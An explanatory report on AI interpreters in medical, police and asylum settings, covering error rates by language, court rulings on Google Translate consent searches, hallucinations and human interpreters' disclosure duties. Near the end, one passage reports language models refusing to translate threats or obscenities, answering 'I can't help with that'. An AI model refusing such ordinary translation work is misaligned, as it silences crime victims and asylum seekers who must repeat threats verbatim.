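# Should AI interpreters disclose their uncertainty in high-stakes, low-resource languages?

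## What AI interpreters do and why their users cannot check them

An AI interpreter is a computer system that translates speech or text during a live exchange, such as a medical appointment, a police interview or an asylum hearing. Some are dedicated translation products, like the voice mode of Google Translate, and others run on general language models, the kind behind chatbots. One person speaks, the system translates, and the other person answers.

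Translators can correct a document in advance, but interpreting happens live, "leaving no time for human review or correction", according to Haynes (2026) in *AI and Language Access in Health Care*, a report on clinics and hospitals in California. A human interpreter who misses a word can interrupt and ask. Lopez Vera (2026) argues in *Ethical Risks and Structural Implications of AI-Mediated Medical Interpreting* that AI interpreters mostly do not, and that they deliver right and wrong renderings with the same apparent confidence.

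### From speech to speech

An AI interpreter is usually a chain of three programs. Suppose a doctor asks a patient in English whether the IV hurts. A speech recognition program turns the sound into English text. A translation program, nowadays often a large language model, translates the text into Tigrinya, a language of Eritrea and northern Ethiopia. A speech synthesis program reads the Tigrinya aloud. The patient's answer goes through the same three steps in the other direction, which requires a program that can recognise spoken Tigrinya.

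Each program works only from the previous one's output. If the recogniser writes "ivy" where the doctor said "IV", the translation program receives a question about a plant. It may translate that question perfectly, and the synthetic voice will pronounce it clearly, but neither program has the original audio that could have shown which word the doctor meant.

Singh, Jaimes Garcia and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating LingualAI*, describe the same problem in a system built at their own university in Houston. The system refines the clinical wording before translating it. Background noise, accents and unfinished sentences cause errors at the start of the chain. Ambiguous terms cause them in the middle, and at the end the voice may stress the wrong word. Early errors compound. If each of three programs handled 95% of passages correctly, and their errors were independent, only 0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95,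 or about 86%, would come through without an error. Real errors probably cluster, because a mumbled sentence causes trouble at every stage, so the true loss could be smaller.

Some newer systems replace the chain with a single model that takes in speech and puts out speech. *Machine interpreting competitiveness* (2026), a study of simultaneous interpreting between English and Chinese, cites one of them, Seed LiveInterpret 2.0, from the Chinese company ByteDance. ByteDance advertises a three-second delay and a synthetic copy of the speaker's voice.

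A single model can in principle use information that a transcript omits, such as the rise in the voice that turns a statement into a question. But a simultaneous system can still pass on early mistakes, because it starts translating before the speaker has finished and cannot take back a phrase the listener has already heard. A single model also need not produce a transcript that users could check. LingualAI, which works as a chain, shows the transcript and translation on screen during the conversation, and an English-speaking doctor who looked would spot "ivy" at once.

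### Languages with little data

A low-resource language is one with little text or recorded speech available for training, however many people speak it. Pashto has tens of millions of speakers in Afghanistan and Pakistan. Tigrinya and Haitian Creole have millions each, and K'iche', a Mayan language of Guatemala, has around a million. All four have far less digitised text than Dutch or Czech, and even less text paired with translations. Lopez Vera writes that such languages also lack annotated training material.

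Scarce data makes translations less accurate without making them sound worse, at least when the target is a language with plentiful text, such as English. A translation model learns which expressions correspond from pairs of sentences that mean the same thing in two languages, and it learns what a normal sentence looks like partly from ordinary text in a single language. For Tigrinya into English, the pairs are few, while the supply of English text is practically unlimited. The model therefore becomes good at producing English long before it becomes good at matching that English to what a Tigrinya speaker meant. Given an unfamiliar idiom, it still produces a probable English sentence, which reads well whether or not it is correct.

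Machine translation into a low-resource language loses fluency as well as accuracy. *Labadain-MedQA* (2026) compared human and machine translations of medical texts into Tetun, a low-resource language of East Timor. Raters gave the human translations an average of 4.53 for medical accuracy and the machine translations 4.18. The gap in fluency was wider, with averages of 4.33 and 3.86. So a Tetun-speaking patient may well notice that something is wrong, while the doctor hears the patient's answers in polished English and gets no such warning. Lopez Vera, citing systematic reviews, reports that accuracy also falls substantially when the systems translate into English, especially from non-European languages. If that still holds, the doctor, who has the most power in the room, hears translations that are less reliable but more fluent than those the patient hears.

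### Why neither party can check

The doctor knows what she said but cannot tell whether the patient heard the same thing, and neither can the patient. Finding an error requires comparing the original with the translation and understanding both, and anyone who could do that would not need an interpreter. The on-screen transcript only helps users check whether the system recognized the speech correctly.

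Conversation offers indirect signs of gross errors. When an answer has nothing to do with the question, people suspect a mistake and ask again. Subtler errors can go unnoticed, as in Lopez Vera's example of a patient who describes tightness in the chest with an idiom. The system translates it as "discomfort" when "pressure" would have been closer. "Discomfort" is a sensible thing for a patient to say, so the doctor has no reason to question it.

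Checking an interpreter's renderings, which the doctor and patient cannot do themselves, takes researchers considerable work. In *Google Translate Voice App vs. Qualified Interpreters*, Feinberg, Lee-Laminack and colleagues (2026) tested whether renderings of doctors' speech were right. They had professional translators put every rendering back into English without seeing the original, researchers compare the result with what the doctor had said, and a clinician judge whether the differences mattered. Even people who know both languages do not always agree about a rendering. When Singh and colleagues had nine bilingual clinicians rate renderings between English and Spanish, agreement among them was 0.31 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Singh and colleagues attributed much of the disagreement to the clinicians' different standards, particularly for voice and delivery.

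How fluent an interpretation sounds is a poor guide to its accuracy. In that study, LingualAI's renderings scored 3.72 out of 5 for fluency and 4.70 for meaning, so a listener who distrusted them for sounding wooden would have underestimated their accuracy. Briva-Iglesias (2026), in *Artificial intelligence language technologies in multilingual healthcare*, a review of recent research, warns that fluent output can also hide omissions and mistranslations. A patient's comfort is not a reliable guide either. According to the review *Beyond translation*, patients often find even imperfect AI interpreting reassuring, while clinicians worry about errors.

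Only the system has access to both the original and the translation. LingualAI gives its users some feedback on translation quality, but how far anyone could trust such feedback depends on calibration, or how closely a system's confidence matches its accuracy.

### How accuracy varies by language

Much of the older research is now out of date. Haynes recalls discharge instructions in which "take with food" became "eat it as food", and Singh and colleagues cite an earlier test of three commercial apps in which none was suitable for safe two-way conversation between clinician and patient. *What do the metrics mean?* (2026), a review of how researchers measure interpreting, reports from this earlier work that speech translation apps did much better in European languages. Consultations went best when everyone spoke plainly and in full sentences.

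*There's not an APP for That* (2026), the preprint of the Feinberg study, compares Google Translate with human interpreters on 14 passages from recordings of real outpatient visits. The passages averaged 78.5 words, including each "ah" and "um". In early 2026 an investigator read each one into the app's voice mode on an iPhone, once for each of six languages. Human interpreters rendered the same passages from the recordings. The clinician who assessed the renderings did not know the language, as doctors often don't, and did not know whether a person or the app had produced each one. The clinician found clinically significant errors in 33.3% of the app's renderings and 4.8% of the interpreters'. The preprint also breaks the errors down by language.

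| Language | App: renderings with a clinically significant error, out of 14 | Human interpreters: the same, out of 14 |
|---|---|---|
| Spanish | 2 | 0 |
| Vietnamese | 2 | 1 |
| Amharic | 4 | 3 |
| Arabic | 5 | 0 |
| Burmese | 8 | 0 |
| Swahili | 7 | 0 |

Both versions of the study list six languages, although the preprint's abstract mentions seven. The abstract also describes the interpreters as certified, but according to the published version they had completed one of two four-week courses and none held national certification. They were therefore competent but not the most qualified interpreters available. Three of their four errors were in Amharic, where the app did only slightly worse. With 14 renderings per language, this may reflect a single interpreter, but it suggests that human interpreters can also make mistakes in less common languages.

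Feinberg and colleagues estimated that the odds of a clinically significant error in the app's renderings were 4.1 times as high in the four less common languages as in Spanish and Vietnamese. The sample was only fourteen passages, and the 95% confidence interval runs from 1.3 to 12.8. It seems fairly secure that the odds are higher in the less common languages, but how much higher is uncertain. The study tested the app only from English into other languages, so it doesn't cover patients' replies. Doctors used to the app would also probably give it shorter sentences than the study did.

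In Spanish, under easier conditions, AI interpreting comes close to human interpreting. Singh and colleagues staged three scripted ear, nose and throat visits and had both LingualAI and certified interpreters interpret them. They decided beforehand to count the system as no worse than a human if it trailed by less than 0.30 points on a five-point scale, allowing for statistical error. It passed on terminology (4.75 against 4.81) and meaning (4.70 against 4.82), but failed on clarity and, by a wide margin, on fluency. Clinicians were also less confident in using its interpretations for care (4.22 against 4.82). A university was testing its own product on actors' lines in a language with abundant data, so these results are probably at the favourable end of how AI interpreters perform.

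There are more studies of written text. *Evaluation of the accuracy and safety of machine translation*, by Kong, Fernandez and colleagues, tested ChatGPT-4 and Google Translate on emergency department discharge instructions. Both got at least 90% of sentences right in Spanish and Chinese. *Beyond translation* reports that in Russian, ChatGPT-4 got about 89% right and Google Translate about 80%, and up to 6% of sets of instructions contained a potentially harmful error. Russian text is plentiful, so a lack of data cannot fully explain the lower accuracy. In another study of discharge instructions, described by Briva-Iglesias, AI translation matched professional translation in Spanish but not in Chinese, Vietnamese or Somali.

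In *Multi-Method Validation of Large Language Model Medical Translation*, however, Anyaegbuna, Perez Guerrero and colleagues (2026) found no significant difference in quality between high-resource languages such as Spanish and two low-resource ones, Tagalog and Haitian Creole. They had four stronger models, including GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.5, translate 22 medical documents into eight languages, and measured quality with an automated score of how similar two texts are in meaning. Such scores tend to detect a change of subject but miss medically dangerous errors such as a dropped "not" or a wrong dose. The p-value of 0.066 was also close to the conventional threshold of 0.05. Still, the result is a reason not to assume that the gaps in older studies carry over to current models. There is less reason for optimism about live speech, where Briva-Iglesias finds the evidence thinner and harder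 to interpret, because better translation does not help a speech recogniser trained on little Tigrinya.

### Where people use them, and why no human is at hand

American clinics can already buy AI interpreting. Haynes lists start-ups such as No Barrier, which operates at more than 150 sites in 12 states, and Opalite Health, which offers more than 150 languages and whose customers use it in clinical discussions as well as for paperwork. LanguageLine, a long-established interpreting agency, sells an automated interpreter that can hand over to a human. These descriptions rest largely on the companies' own accounts. Asian Health Services in Oakland, however, leaves interpreting to people and uses AI for documents, with staff reviewing the output. Doctors and nurses in volunteer clinics that serve refugees and immigrants mostly use the free Google Translate app, according to Feinberg and colleagues.

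Public hospitals elsewhere are also trying AI interpreters. In 2026, Monash Health, a large service in Melbourne where 45% of patients speak a language other than English at home, began trialling a real-time system, starting with ten commonly spoken languages (Lagonsin, 2026, *Monash Health trials Heidi AI translation in hospitals*). Monash still uses professional interpreters, especially for complex or sensitive conversations.

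St James's Hospital in Dublin asked technology companies for quotations in July 2026. Mc Donagh (2026), in *St James's Hospital seeking tech solution after hiring interpreters 9,382 times*, reports that staff wanted something they could use immediately when they urgently needed to make themselves understood, and in short appointments with quick questions about medical history. By December, the columnist Newton Emerson was treating AI translation in an emergency department as good news. His column *Lost in translation* (Emerson, 2026), which the Irish Times indexes under St James's, argues that if it can work there, it can succeed in most places. But that depends on the languages. Ukrainian, Russian, Romanian, Portuguese and Polish made up about 70% of the hospital's interpreter bookings in 2025, and success in those five would be weak evidence that AI translation works in Tigrinya.

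Courts appear to be moving more slowly. In the summer of 2026, the Irish Courts Service, which spends about €4 million a year on translation and interpreting, was considering AI translators to save money (Murphy, 2026, *Courts Service considers implementing AI translators in bid to save money*). Accuracy studies come overwhelmingly from medicine, although the two parties in an asylum interview are in the same position as a doctor and patient, and often rely on interpreting in a lower-resource language.

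Cost is part of the appeal of AI interpreters everywhere. Haynes gives typical American prices for human interpreters of $2 to $5 a minute by telephone and $45 to $150 or more an hour in person, with minimum charges. But even those who can pay may not find an interpreter, especially at night. Contra Costa Health, a county system in California, has 11 full-time interpreters for more than a dozen languages, including Khmu and Mayan, and struggles most at night. Its staff told Haynes that some patients had arrived in the emergency room or in labour speaking languages nobody could interpret, even through LanguageLine. At a Californian health plan, demand for a rare language jumps when a few members need a lot of care, then falls, which makes staffing hard to plan. Agencies that advertise hundreds of languages count any language with at least some interpreter coverage, including rare ones with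 long waits.

Without an AI interpreter, patients would therefore often have no interpreter. Almost 700,000 people in North West London do not speak English as their primary language, and Imperial College London reports that hospitals there do not consistently use professional interpreters, particularly when discharging patients. Many families get instructions about medicines and follow-up care in English, or through informal translation that nobody has checked.

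## What an interpreter can be unsure of

Interpreters, human or machine, can be unsure which words the speaker used, what the speaker meant by them, or how to express that in the other language. They can also be unsure whether they know both languages well enough to attempt the job. Each kind of doubt has its own remedy, so a doctor told only that a translation is "70% certain" can't tell whether to ask the patient to speak up, rephrase the question, or find a human interpreter.

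### Words, meaning, wording and language

An interpreter can be unsure which words were said because of noise, accent, dialect or mumbling. In a loud emergency department, "fifteen milligrams" and "fifty milligrams" can sound the same. Speech recognition programs generally compute probabilities for several possible transcripts, which give some measure of this uncertainty, even if the programs pass only the most likely transcript to the translation program. The speaker can usually resolve the uncertainty by repeating the sentence.

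An interpreter can recognize every word and still be unsure of the meaning. *Detecting Hallucinated Content in Conditional Neural Sequence Generation* (2020) gives the example of a Chinese sentence that translates equally well as "My chest hurts badly today" and "My breast hurts badly today", because one Chinese word covers both. A doctor would want to know which, since chest pain might mean a heart attack. The sentence doesn't contain the answer, so no amount of training would let a system extract it. The rest of the conversation might help, and the patient could say which was meant.

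An interpreter can understand the speaker but be unsure of the wording when the other language has no matching term. Pashto has a word, *māmā*, for a mother's brother, while English has only "uncle". A system translating from Pashto can say "uncle" and lose a detail, or say "my mother's brother" and sound slightly odd. Translating "my uncle" into Pashto is harder, because the system has to pick a side of the family and the English speaker may not have mentioned one.

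An interpreter can also be unsure of the language as a whole. Muhammed Yaseen, a translator quoted in Rest of World's *AI translation is jeopardizing Afghan asylum claims* (2023), found that the tools he tried could not translate some Dari kinship terms and military ranks. The kinship terms may have no neat English equivalent, but most ranks do, so a tool that fails on ranks probably has not learned the vocabulary. Sometimes the product doesn't list the language separately. Leila Lorenzo of Respond Crisis Translation, a group that translates for asylum seekers, pointed out in PBS News Hour's *Translation technology jeopardizes Afghan asylum-seekers* (2023) that Google Translate treated Dari as Persian. A Dari speaker who selected "Persian" would get no indication that the system might translate the Persian of Tehran much better than that of Kabul.

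Machine learning researchers distinguish aleatoric uncertainty, which comes from the input, from epistemic uncertainty, which comes from gaps in what a model has learned. Noise and ambiguity are mostly aleatoric, and people in the room can often resolve them. But if the system has learned little Tigrinya, a patient can't improve the translation by repeating herself, and the useful response is to find someone who speaks the language.

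A system can also be wrong when its confidence is high. A translation model assigns probabilities to possible next words, and if it models English well but the original language poorly, it can give a high probability to something the speaker never said. It can also learn an incorrect translation from bad training data and produce it with high confidence. A confidence threshold would miss both errors because it triggers a warning only when confidence is low.

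rpstranslations (2026), in *The Scariest AI Interpreting and Translation True Stories*, a blog post by a professional interpreter, recounts what can happen when readers see no sign of doubt. In 2017 a Palestinian construction worker posted a photograph of himself beside a bulldozer with a caption that meant "good morning". Facebook's automatic translation turned it into "attack them" in Hebrew. Israeli police arrested him and questioned him for several hours, reportedly without any Arabic-speaking officer having read the original. Facebook's model may have been very sure of the translation or hardly sure at all. The police saw the same Hebrew either way.

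### The speaker's doubt and the interpreter's

A speaker's doubts are part of what the interpreter has to translate. If a witness says "I think he had a knife", a translation that omits "I think" is as wrong as one that omits the knife. The interpreter's own doubt is not part of the testimony, so the interpreter has to convey it separately, in a form that nobody could mistake for the witness's words.

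Suppose a woman tells a police officer, through an AI interpreter, "Two soldiers came to the house. I think one was called Dawit. My uncle let them in." She watched her uncle open the door but only half remembers the soldier's name. A lorry passes as she says "uncle", so the system gives that word a probability of 60% and "cousin" 40%. A good interpreter would translate all three sentences as she said them, then add that the word for the relative was hard to hear. A system trained to hedge when unsure and to sound natural might produce, "Two soldiers came to the house. One was called Dawit. I think my uncle let them in."

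The officer still hears one "I think", but about the wrong fact. He may write down the name as a firm identification and press her on why she isn't sure who opened her door. Months later, through a human interpreter, she will sound certain about her uncle and unsure about the name. Her two statements will conflict on both points, although she said the same thing each time.

Keeping the two doubts separate also helps the officer decide what to do next. If the witness is unsure, he should ask what she saw and how well she saw it, but if the system is unsure, he only needs to ask her to repeat a word.

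In speech, listeners can easily confuse the interpreter's doubt with the witness's. Interpreters speak in the first person on the speaker's behalf, so "I" normally means the witness. When a synthetic voice says "I'm not certain" in the middle of a rendering, listeners will naturally attribute the doubt to the witness, especially if the system imitates her voice, as ByteDance's is meant to. Human interpreters, who have a duty to ask for clarification, avoid this problem by calling themselves "the interpreter". An AI interpreter could do the same, use a different voice, or show its doubts on a screen.

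A speaker's hedges can also disappear when the translation itself is not uncertain. The Houston system refines clinical wording before translating it. Any program that tidies speech this way could remove "I think" or "maybe" as filler, along with "ah" and "um", and make a witness sound surer than she was.

### "Can I search the car?"

Several American courts have had to decide whether a driver who spoke little English understood a police officer who used Google Translate to ask to search the car. Without a warrant, the search is generally lawful only if the driver freely agreed, and the prosecution has to prove it. The drivers spoke Spanish, so a shortage of training data does not explain what went wrong.

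The fullest account of such a conversation is in *United States of America v. Omar Cruz-Zamora*, a 2018 ruling by the U.S. District Court for the District of Kansas. Ryan Wolting, a state trooper, stopped Cruz-Zamora on a highway on September 21, 2017. Wolting typed questions into Google Translate on his in-car laptop, and Cruz-Zamora read the Spanish off the screen. Wolting testified that he typed "Can I search the car" or "Can I search your car", then pointed to his own eyes and to the car, and that Cruz-Zamora answered "yeah, yeah, go". Wolting found about 14 pounds of methamphetamine and cocaine.

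Google Translate rendered "Can I search the car" as "¿Puedo buscar el auto?" English uses the same verb in "search a car" and "search for a car", but Spanish generally uses *registrar* for a police search and *buscar* for looking for something. Google Translate turned the Spanish question back into English as "Can I find the car?" Cruz-Zamora may well have read it that way. Shortly before he said yes, he said something that one court interpreter translated as "it is in front of the car because I'm going to look for it". He then said "¿Cómo?", which the same interpreter translated as "How?" A second interpreter, Sara Gardner, testified that it could also mean "What do you mean?"

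Wolting typed his question, so speech recognition errors played no part, and an English speaker would have understood what a trooper meant by it. The uncertainty was about which Spanish verb to use. Google Translate received one sentence and no information that a police officer was asking, but a system with good Spanish should still have treated *registrar* as a serious alternative to *buscar*. A system could usefully warn users when two similarly likely translations have different meanings. A current language model given the setting would probably choose a better verb to begin with.

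A general notice that translations may contain errors would probably have changed little. Wolting had already rephrased several questions, and Gardner counted nine times when Cruz-Zamora said he did not understand. Wolting also admitted that a live interpreter would have been more reliable. If a specific notice had told Wolting that the Spanish might mean "find the car", he could have asked whether he might look inside instead. A notice in Spanish would also have helped Cruz-Zamora, who testified that he did not realise he had a choice.

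The car's camera captured Cruz-Zamora's spoken answers, but nobody kept the questions Wolting typed or the Spanish that appeared on the screen. The judge, Carlos Murguia, could not establish which question Cruz-Zamora was answering when he said "yes".

The government also argued that even if Cruz-Zamora had misunderstood, Wolting had relied on Google in good faith, since someone who speaks no Spanish cannot tell whether any interpretation is accurate, human or machine. Murguia rejected this argument and suppressed the drugs as evidence. He held that Google Translate might be a reasonable way to ask a driver's name or destination, but not to obtain consent to a search, especially when the officer had better options. A year earlier, a federal court in Texas had accepted the good-faith argument in *Salas Antuna*, where an officer also used "Puedo buscar". But that officer had first asked in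 English, and the driver had responded by opening the boot, which was decent evidence that he understood. An officer who had seen a warning on the screen would find it harder to argue good faith.

A better verb may not satisfy a court either. In a 2021 case from Pennsylvania, the app did produce *registrar*. According to Techdirt's *Court Says Google Translate Isn't Reliable Enough To Determine Consent* (2021), the judge was unconvinced because the government had offered no evidence that *registrar* means "to search", which any bilingual witness could have confirmed. Slator's *Google Translate for Police Translation Communication* adds that the judge nevertheless declined to suppress the fentanyl the officer had found. If the app had stored each rendering with its likely alternatives, the court could at least have asked an expert about them.

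### The request to "see" the luggage

On December 12, 2018, another trooper, Jeremy Hoy, stopped Vismani Canales Carmenates on Interstate 80 in Pennsylvania. Carmenates said he spoke only Spanish, so the two men passed Hoy's phone back and forth, speaking into Google Translate. Eventually Hoy asked to "see" Carmenates's luggage. Carmenates said "sí" and took out a suitcase. Hoy pointed to a black duffel bag instead and gestured for him to open it. That bag and the others held about 39 pounds of marijuana.

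Judge Dubow (2021), in *Commonwealth of Pennsylvania v. Vismani Canales Carmenates*, describes two separate problems with the conversation. One was that the app lost much of what Carmenates said. If either man paused before finishing a sentence, the app stopped recording and began to translate. It left many of his long answers untranslated and reduced others to short nonsense, such as "you already see the see a bear for the girl". (There was a large stuffed bear in the car.)

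The app had plenty of evidence that something was wrong. Several seconds of speech had produced a few words or none, and the English was so improbable that any language model would have given it a very low score. The app could easily have generated a request to repeat the answer in shorter pieces, which would probably have helped. But Hoy hardly needed a warning to recognize that the output was nonsense. He testified that he had no trouble understanding the answers, though he also conceded that Google Translate was "not 100 percent accurate at times".

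The other problem was the verb "see", and the app may not have been at fault. Carmenates testified that he thought Hoy only wanted to see the luggage, which is what Hoy had asked to do. The English was ambiguous, and an interpreter should normally preserve an ambiguity rather than guess, so the most faithful Spanish would have been just as vague. A system could have asked Hoy whether he meant "look inside". That would have made the request clearer to both men, but it would also have helped a police officer word a request for consent, which goes beyond translation. A low-confidence notice would have been misleading, because the translation of "see" was probably correct.

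Hoy also had a consent form in Spanish in his car and never offered it. The court called this critical because he knew that the app made mistakes and had a reliable alternative at hand. More warnings would have given him little new information, though they might have strengthened the case against him. The court agreed with the trial judge that Carmenates had not validly consented. The language barrier was one of several reasons. Hoy had also not told Carmenates that he could refuse, still held his licence, and had kept him standing in the December cold without a jacket. An earlier panel of the same court had considered the same events in 2020 and found the consent valid.

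### "I" and "we" in an asylum claim

In those searches, both men were present and could have tried again. An error in a written asylum statement may go unnoticed until someone compares it with an interview months later. Uma Mirkhail, a translator with Respond Crisis Translation, told Rest of World about a Pashto-speaking refugee whose claim a US court had denied. The woman had said in her interviews that she went through a certain event alone, but her written statement seemed to place other people with her. Mirkhail found that an automated tool had changed "I" to "we".

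This is a translator's account, without a published court record, and the details vary between sources. Rest of World dates Mirkhail's discovery to 2020. PBS News Hour interviewed an anonymous translator who described what sounds like the same case, but said the language was Dari. Respond Crisis Translation's *AI Machine Translation Jeopardizing Afghan Asylum Claims* mentions at least one rejected Afghan claim "in the past year". These reports may describe one case or several. The group translates for a living and opposes machine translation for this work, so it has a stake, but the error it describes is plausible.

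In writing, Pashto and Dari sometimes distinguish "I" from "we" by a single letter. In Pashto, this is true of the short unstressed pronouns *me* (singular) and *mo* (plural). In a past-tense sentence like "I saw the soldiers", the Pashto verb agrees with the soldiers, so it doesn't show whether the pronoun was misread. In Dari, the letter is in the verb ending, as in "I went" and "we went". Asylum statements mostly describe past events. Nobody has published the woman's original, so we can only guess whether the tool misread such a letter.

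If the original was clearly written, it contained the information the tool needed, and the error came from the tool's limited ability in Pashto. The tool might have given "I" and "we" similar probabilities, in which case a mark on the word could have prompted someone to check it. But it might equally have given "we" a high probability, since that is a normal word in a story about fleeing a country. A notice on the whole document could have stated that a machine had translated it from Pashto and no person had checked it. Whatever probabilities the tool assigned, that notice would have given the judge a reason to consult the original before concluding that the woman had changed her story.

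US asylum law gives such a discrepancy great weight. An applicant can win on testimony alone, but only if the judge finds it credible. Under the U.S. Code's *§ 1158. Asylum*, the judge may consider whether written and spoken statements agree, and may hold a discrepancy against the applicant even if it is not central to the claim. Some courts used to disregard inconsistencies about side issues, but the REAL ID Act replaced that rule for applications filed on or after May 11, 2005, as the U.S. Court of Appeals for the First Circuit explained in *Jabri v. Holder*. A judge can now rely on any inconsistency that bears on the applicant's truthfulness.

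These can be small. In a case that reached the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Eleventh Circuit (2023), an immigration judge had disbelieved an applicant named Serra, partly because he had listed ten countries on his route to the United States in writing and later testified to "about 11 or 12". The other inconsistency was whether he had passed a kidney stone on the day Cuban police beat him or several days afterwards. The Board of Immigration Appeals upheld the judge's finding on those two points. Translation was not the issue there, but numbers and dates are things that a translation system can easily get wrong. The Star's *AI's 'insane' translation mistakes endanger US asylum cases* lists wrong time frames among the errors that critics have seen in asylum papers, along with mixed-up pronouns and names translated as months. (The Spanish name Julio, for example, is also the word for July.)

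Disclosure could help applicants under the same statute. Judges are to weigh inconsistencies in light of all relevant factors, "considering the circumstances under which the statements were made", and an unchecked machine translation is surely such a circumstance. But an applicant can raise it only if she knows the translation may be wrong, and she often cannot read it. A notice in the file would let her lawyer raise the point before the decision, whereas Mirkhail found the error afterward.

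### Invented content

A translation can also contain things the speaker never said, which researchers call hallucinations. *HAT* (Chatterjee, Li and colleagues, 2026), which presents 350,959 samples marked up by professional translators, notes that hallucinations may be fluent. In an example from *Challenging Multilingual LLMs* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2025), the Chinese translation of the English sentence "So I got a Sky Q Mini Box for upstairs" added that the speaker had bought it on Tmall, an Alibaba shopping site. A listener would have no reason to question that. In an asylum interview, an invented shop or street could contradict what the applicant says in a later interview.

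Wu and colleagues at Alibaba and Tianjin University tested 17 language models and found hallucinations in about 33% to 58% of most models' translations. One small model from ByteDance reached 84%. These rates are useful for comparing models, but they greatly overstate how often hallucinations occur, because the test consists entirely of sentences that had already caused hallucinations. To find those sentences, the researchers had four leading models translate about 4 million English sentences, producing some 16 million translations. Three other models flagged suspicious output, and five linguists checked it. This left 5,435 hallucinations, or roughly one for every 3,000 translations, and the researchers then gave the sentences behind them to all 17 models.

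The definition is also broad enough to include output in the wrong language, untranslated text and endless repetition, all of which a listener would notice. About 69% of GPT-4o-mini's hallucinations were in the wrong language. The results for Alibaba's own Qwen3-Max are more worrying for interpreting, because about 69% of its hallucinations were invented additions.

In the original set of sentences, the hallucination rate was highest for the shortest texts, at about 0.24% for those under 50 characters. It fell for medium lengths and rose again for long passages. Many utterances in conversation are short. At 0.24%, a consultation with 200 short utterances would contain 0.48 hallucinations on average, or about one in every two consultations. This estimate is rough because the sentences were written rather than spoken, the models date from 2024 and 2025, and all eleven target languages have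 plentiful data.

Other research also finds that invented translations are rare in clean text. *Hallucinations in Large Multilingual Translation Models* (2023) describes them as substantially rarer than inventions in summaries or answers to questions, though small disturbances such as misspellings can trigger them. Speech recognition errors are similar disturbances, so live interpreting may be more vulnerable than tests on clean text suggest. *Mitigating Hallucinated Translations in Large Language Models with Hallucination-focused Preference Optimization* (2025) reports that training models to prefer faithful translations over hallucinated ones cut the hallucination rate in translations from English by 96% on average, and by 89% in three languages that the training had not covered.

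Evidence is mixed on whether AI systems hallucinate more in low-resource languages. *A multilingual hallucination benchmark* (Thoresen and Smart, 2026) found consistently higher rates in lower-resource European languages, particularly Icelandic. *How Much Do LLMs Hallucinate across Languages?* (2025) covered 30 languages and found no correlation between the hallucination rate and how much text a language has online. Both studies measured answers to questions rather than translations. *HalOmi* (Dale, Voita and colleagues, 2023) tested an older, dedicated translation system in 18 translation directions with varying amounts of data. It covered both invented and omitted content, and found that conclusions about how to detect either in one language pair mostly did not hold for the others. Good results in Spanish are therefore weak evidence that a warning system will work in Tigrinya.

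Language models sometimes add words because they respond to a sentence instead of translating it. In the data for *Fabricator or dynamic translator?* (2026), most of the seriously faulty outputs were refusals to translate or explanations of the translation. The reasons for refusing included obscenities and threatening language. Asylum seekers and crime victims often have to repeat threats word for word. If a woman quotes a man's threat to kill her and the system outputs "I can't help with that" in English, the officer may think she has declined to answer.

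## When human interpreters must say they are unsure

Washington State's *Code of Conduct for Court Interpreters* requires an interpreter to interpret everything a witness says, including threats and obscene, rambling or incoherent speech, without adding or explaining anything. But she must also say so when something stops her from interpreting accurately. Interpreters in hospitals and asylum interviews have a similar duty, though the codes differ on how unsure they must be before they have to disclose it and whom they must tell.

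### In court

American court codes share a basic rule for interpreters who doubt their ability to do an assignment. In the federal version, which appears in the *Code of Ethics* of the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida, interpreters with "any reservation about their ability to satisfy an assignment competently" must immediately tell the judicial authority. Nevada's wording is almost the same, and Iowa's version covers "any concern".

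An interpreter must mention a doubt even if she thinks it is probably unfounded, and the judge decides whether it is worth stopping for. Nevada Courts' *Code of Professional Responsibility Commentary* gives examples. If an unscheduled expert witness starts using technical vocabulary, the interpreter should ask for a short recess to learn it, and tell the judge if she needs longer. She can also chat beforehand with the person she will interpret for, and listen to their accent, rhythm and choice of words to find out whether she can do the job.

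In Washington, where the code is Rule 11.2 of the court rules, an interpreter with reservations must tell the court and all the parties. Under the comments on the rule, which are guidance and carry less authority than the rule itself, interpreters must also immediately address anything that impedes accuracy, including smaller problems such as ambiguities, unfamiliar terms, inaudible speech, background noise or someone talking too fast.

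The comments give two instructions about ambiguity that seem to conflict. Interpreters have to preserve a speaker's ambiguities, but they also have to treat ambiguity as a problem to address at once. The most natural reading is that an interpreter preserves an ambiguity when the other language allows it and asks for clarification when it doesn't. She would probably leave the Pennsylvania trooper's "see" ambiguous in Spanish, but she would have to ask whether the Chinese sentence meant a painful chest or a painful breast, because that is hard to leave ambiguous in English.

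Washington also has guidance for work that interpreters normally shouldn't do. They should avoid sight translation of evidence, which means reading a document in one language aloud in another, and courts should not have them interpret recordings, such as 911 calls, on the spot. Someone should prepare a written translation in advance. If the judge orders the interpreter to go ahead anyway, she should comply but state on the record that she cannot guarantee accuracy. She gives this warning however confident she feels, because it is based on how she has to work. Anyone who later reads the record, such as an appeal judge, will see it.

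When the other language has no equivalent term, under the Iowa Judicial Branch's *Code of Professional Conduct for Court Interpreters and Translators* (2017), the interpreter asks the judge's permission to explain the problem and offers the most accurate rendering she can. If no judge is present, she tells the lawyers. When two interpreters work as a team in Iowa, the one who is not interpreting listens for mistakes and, if she hears one, asks the judge's permission to discuss it with her colleague. This safeguard can catch errors that the first interpreter has no doubts about.

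### In hospitals and clinics

A medical appointment has no judge and usually no transcript, so the interpreter decides when to stop the conversation. The main American guidance comes from a professional body, the National Council on Interpreting in Health Care (NCIHC). Its *National Standards of Practice for Interpreters in Health Care* (2005) says interpreters should correct their errors, disclose the limits of their skills and say when tiredness might affect their accuracy. It also says that an interpreter who needs something explained should tell everyone, beginning with words like "I, the interpreter, did not understand".

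In one of the 2005 examples, a doctor asks an interpreter who lacks sight translation skills to read a surgery consent form aloud in the patient's language. The interpreter asks the doctor to explain the form instead, and interprets the explanation. This is better than a disclaimer because the patient gets an explanation the interpreter can convey well, and can ask the doctor questions about it.

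NCIHC has since drafted a revision, after gathering views from interpreters, patients and clinicians in 2024, according to its *Code of Ethics Feedback Survey*. Under the draft's standard 1.3, explained in NCIHC's *Prompts and Examples*, interpreters ask for clarification when they meet an unfamiliar word or can't tell what a word means in context. For example, they might ask a doctor to spell the name of a drug. In another example, a doctor discussing end-of-life care uses the phrase "comfort measures only", and the interpreter asks whether this means stopping curative treatment, starting hospice care or just managing pain.

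Standard 1.4 covers mistakes. In the 2005 example, the interpreter corrects an omitted word as soon as possible, while the draft leaves her to judge how much an error matters and when to correct it. Standard 2.1 requires openness, which includes making clear when she is speaking for herself and telling everyone what was said in any side conversation.

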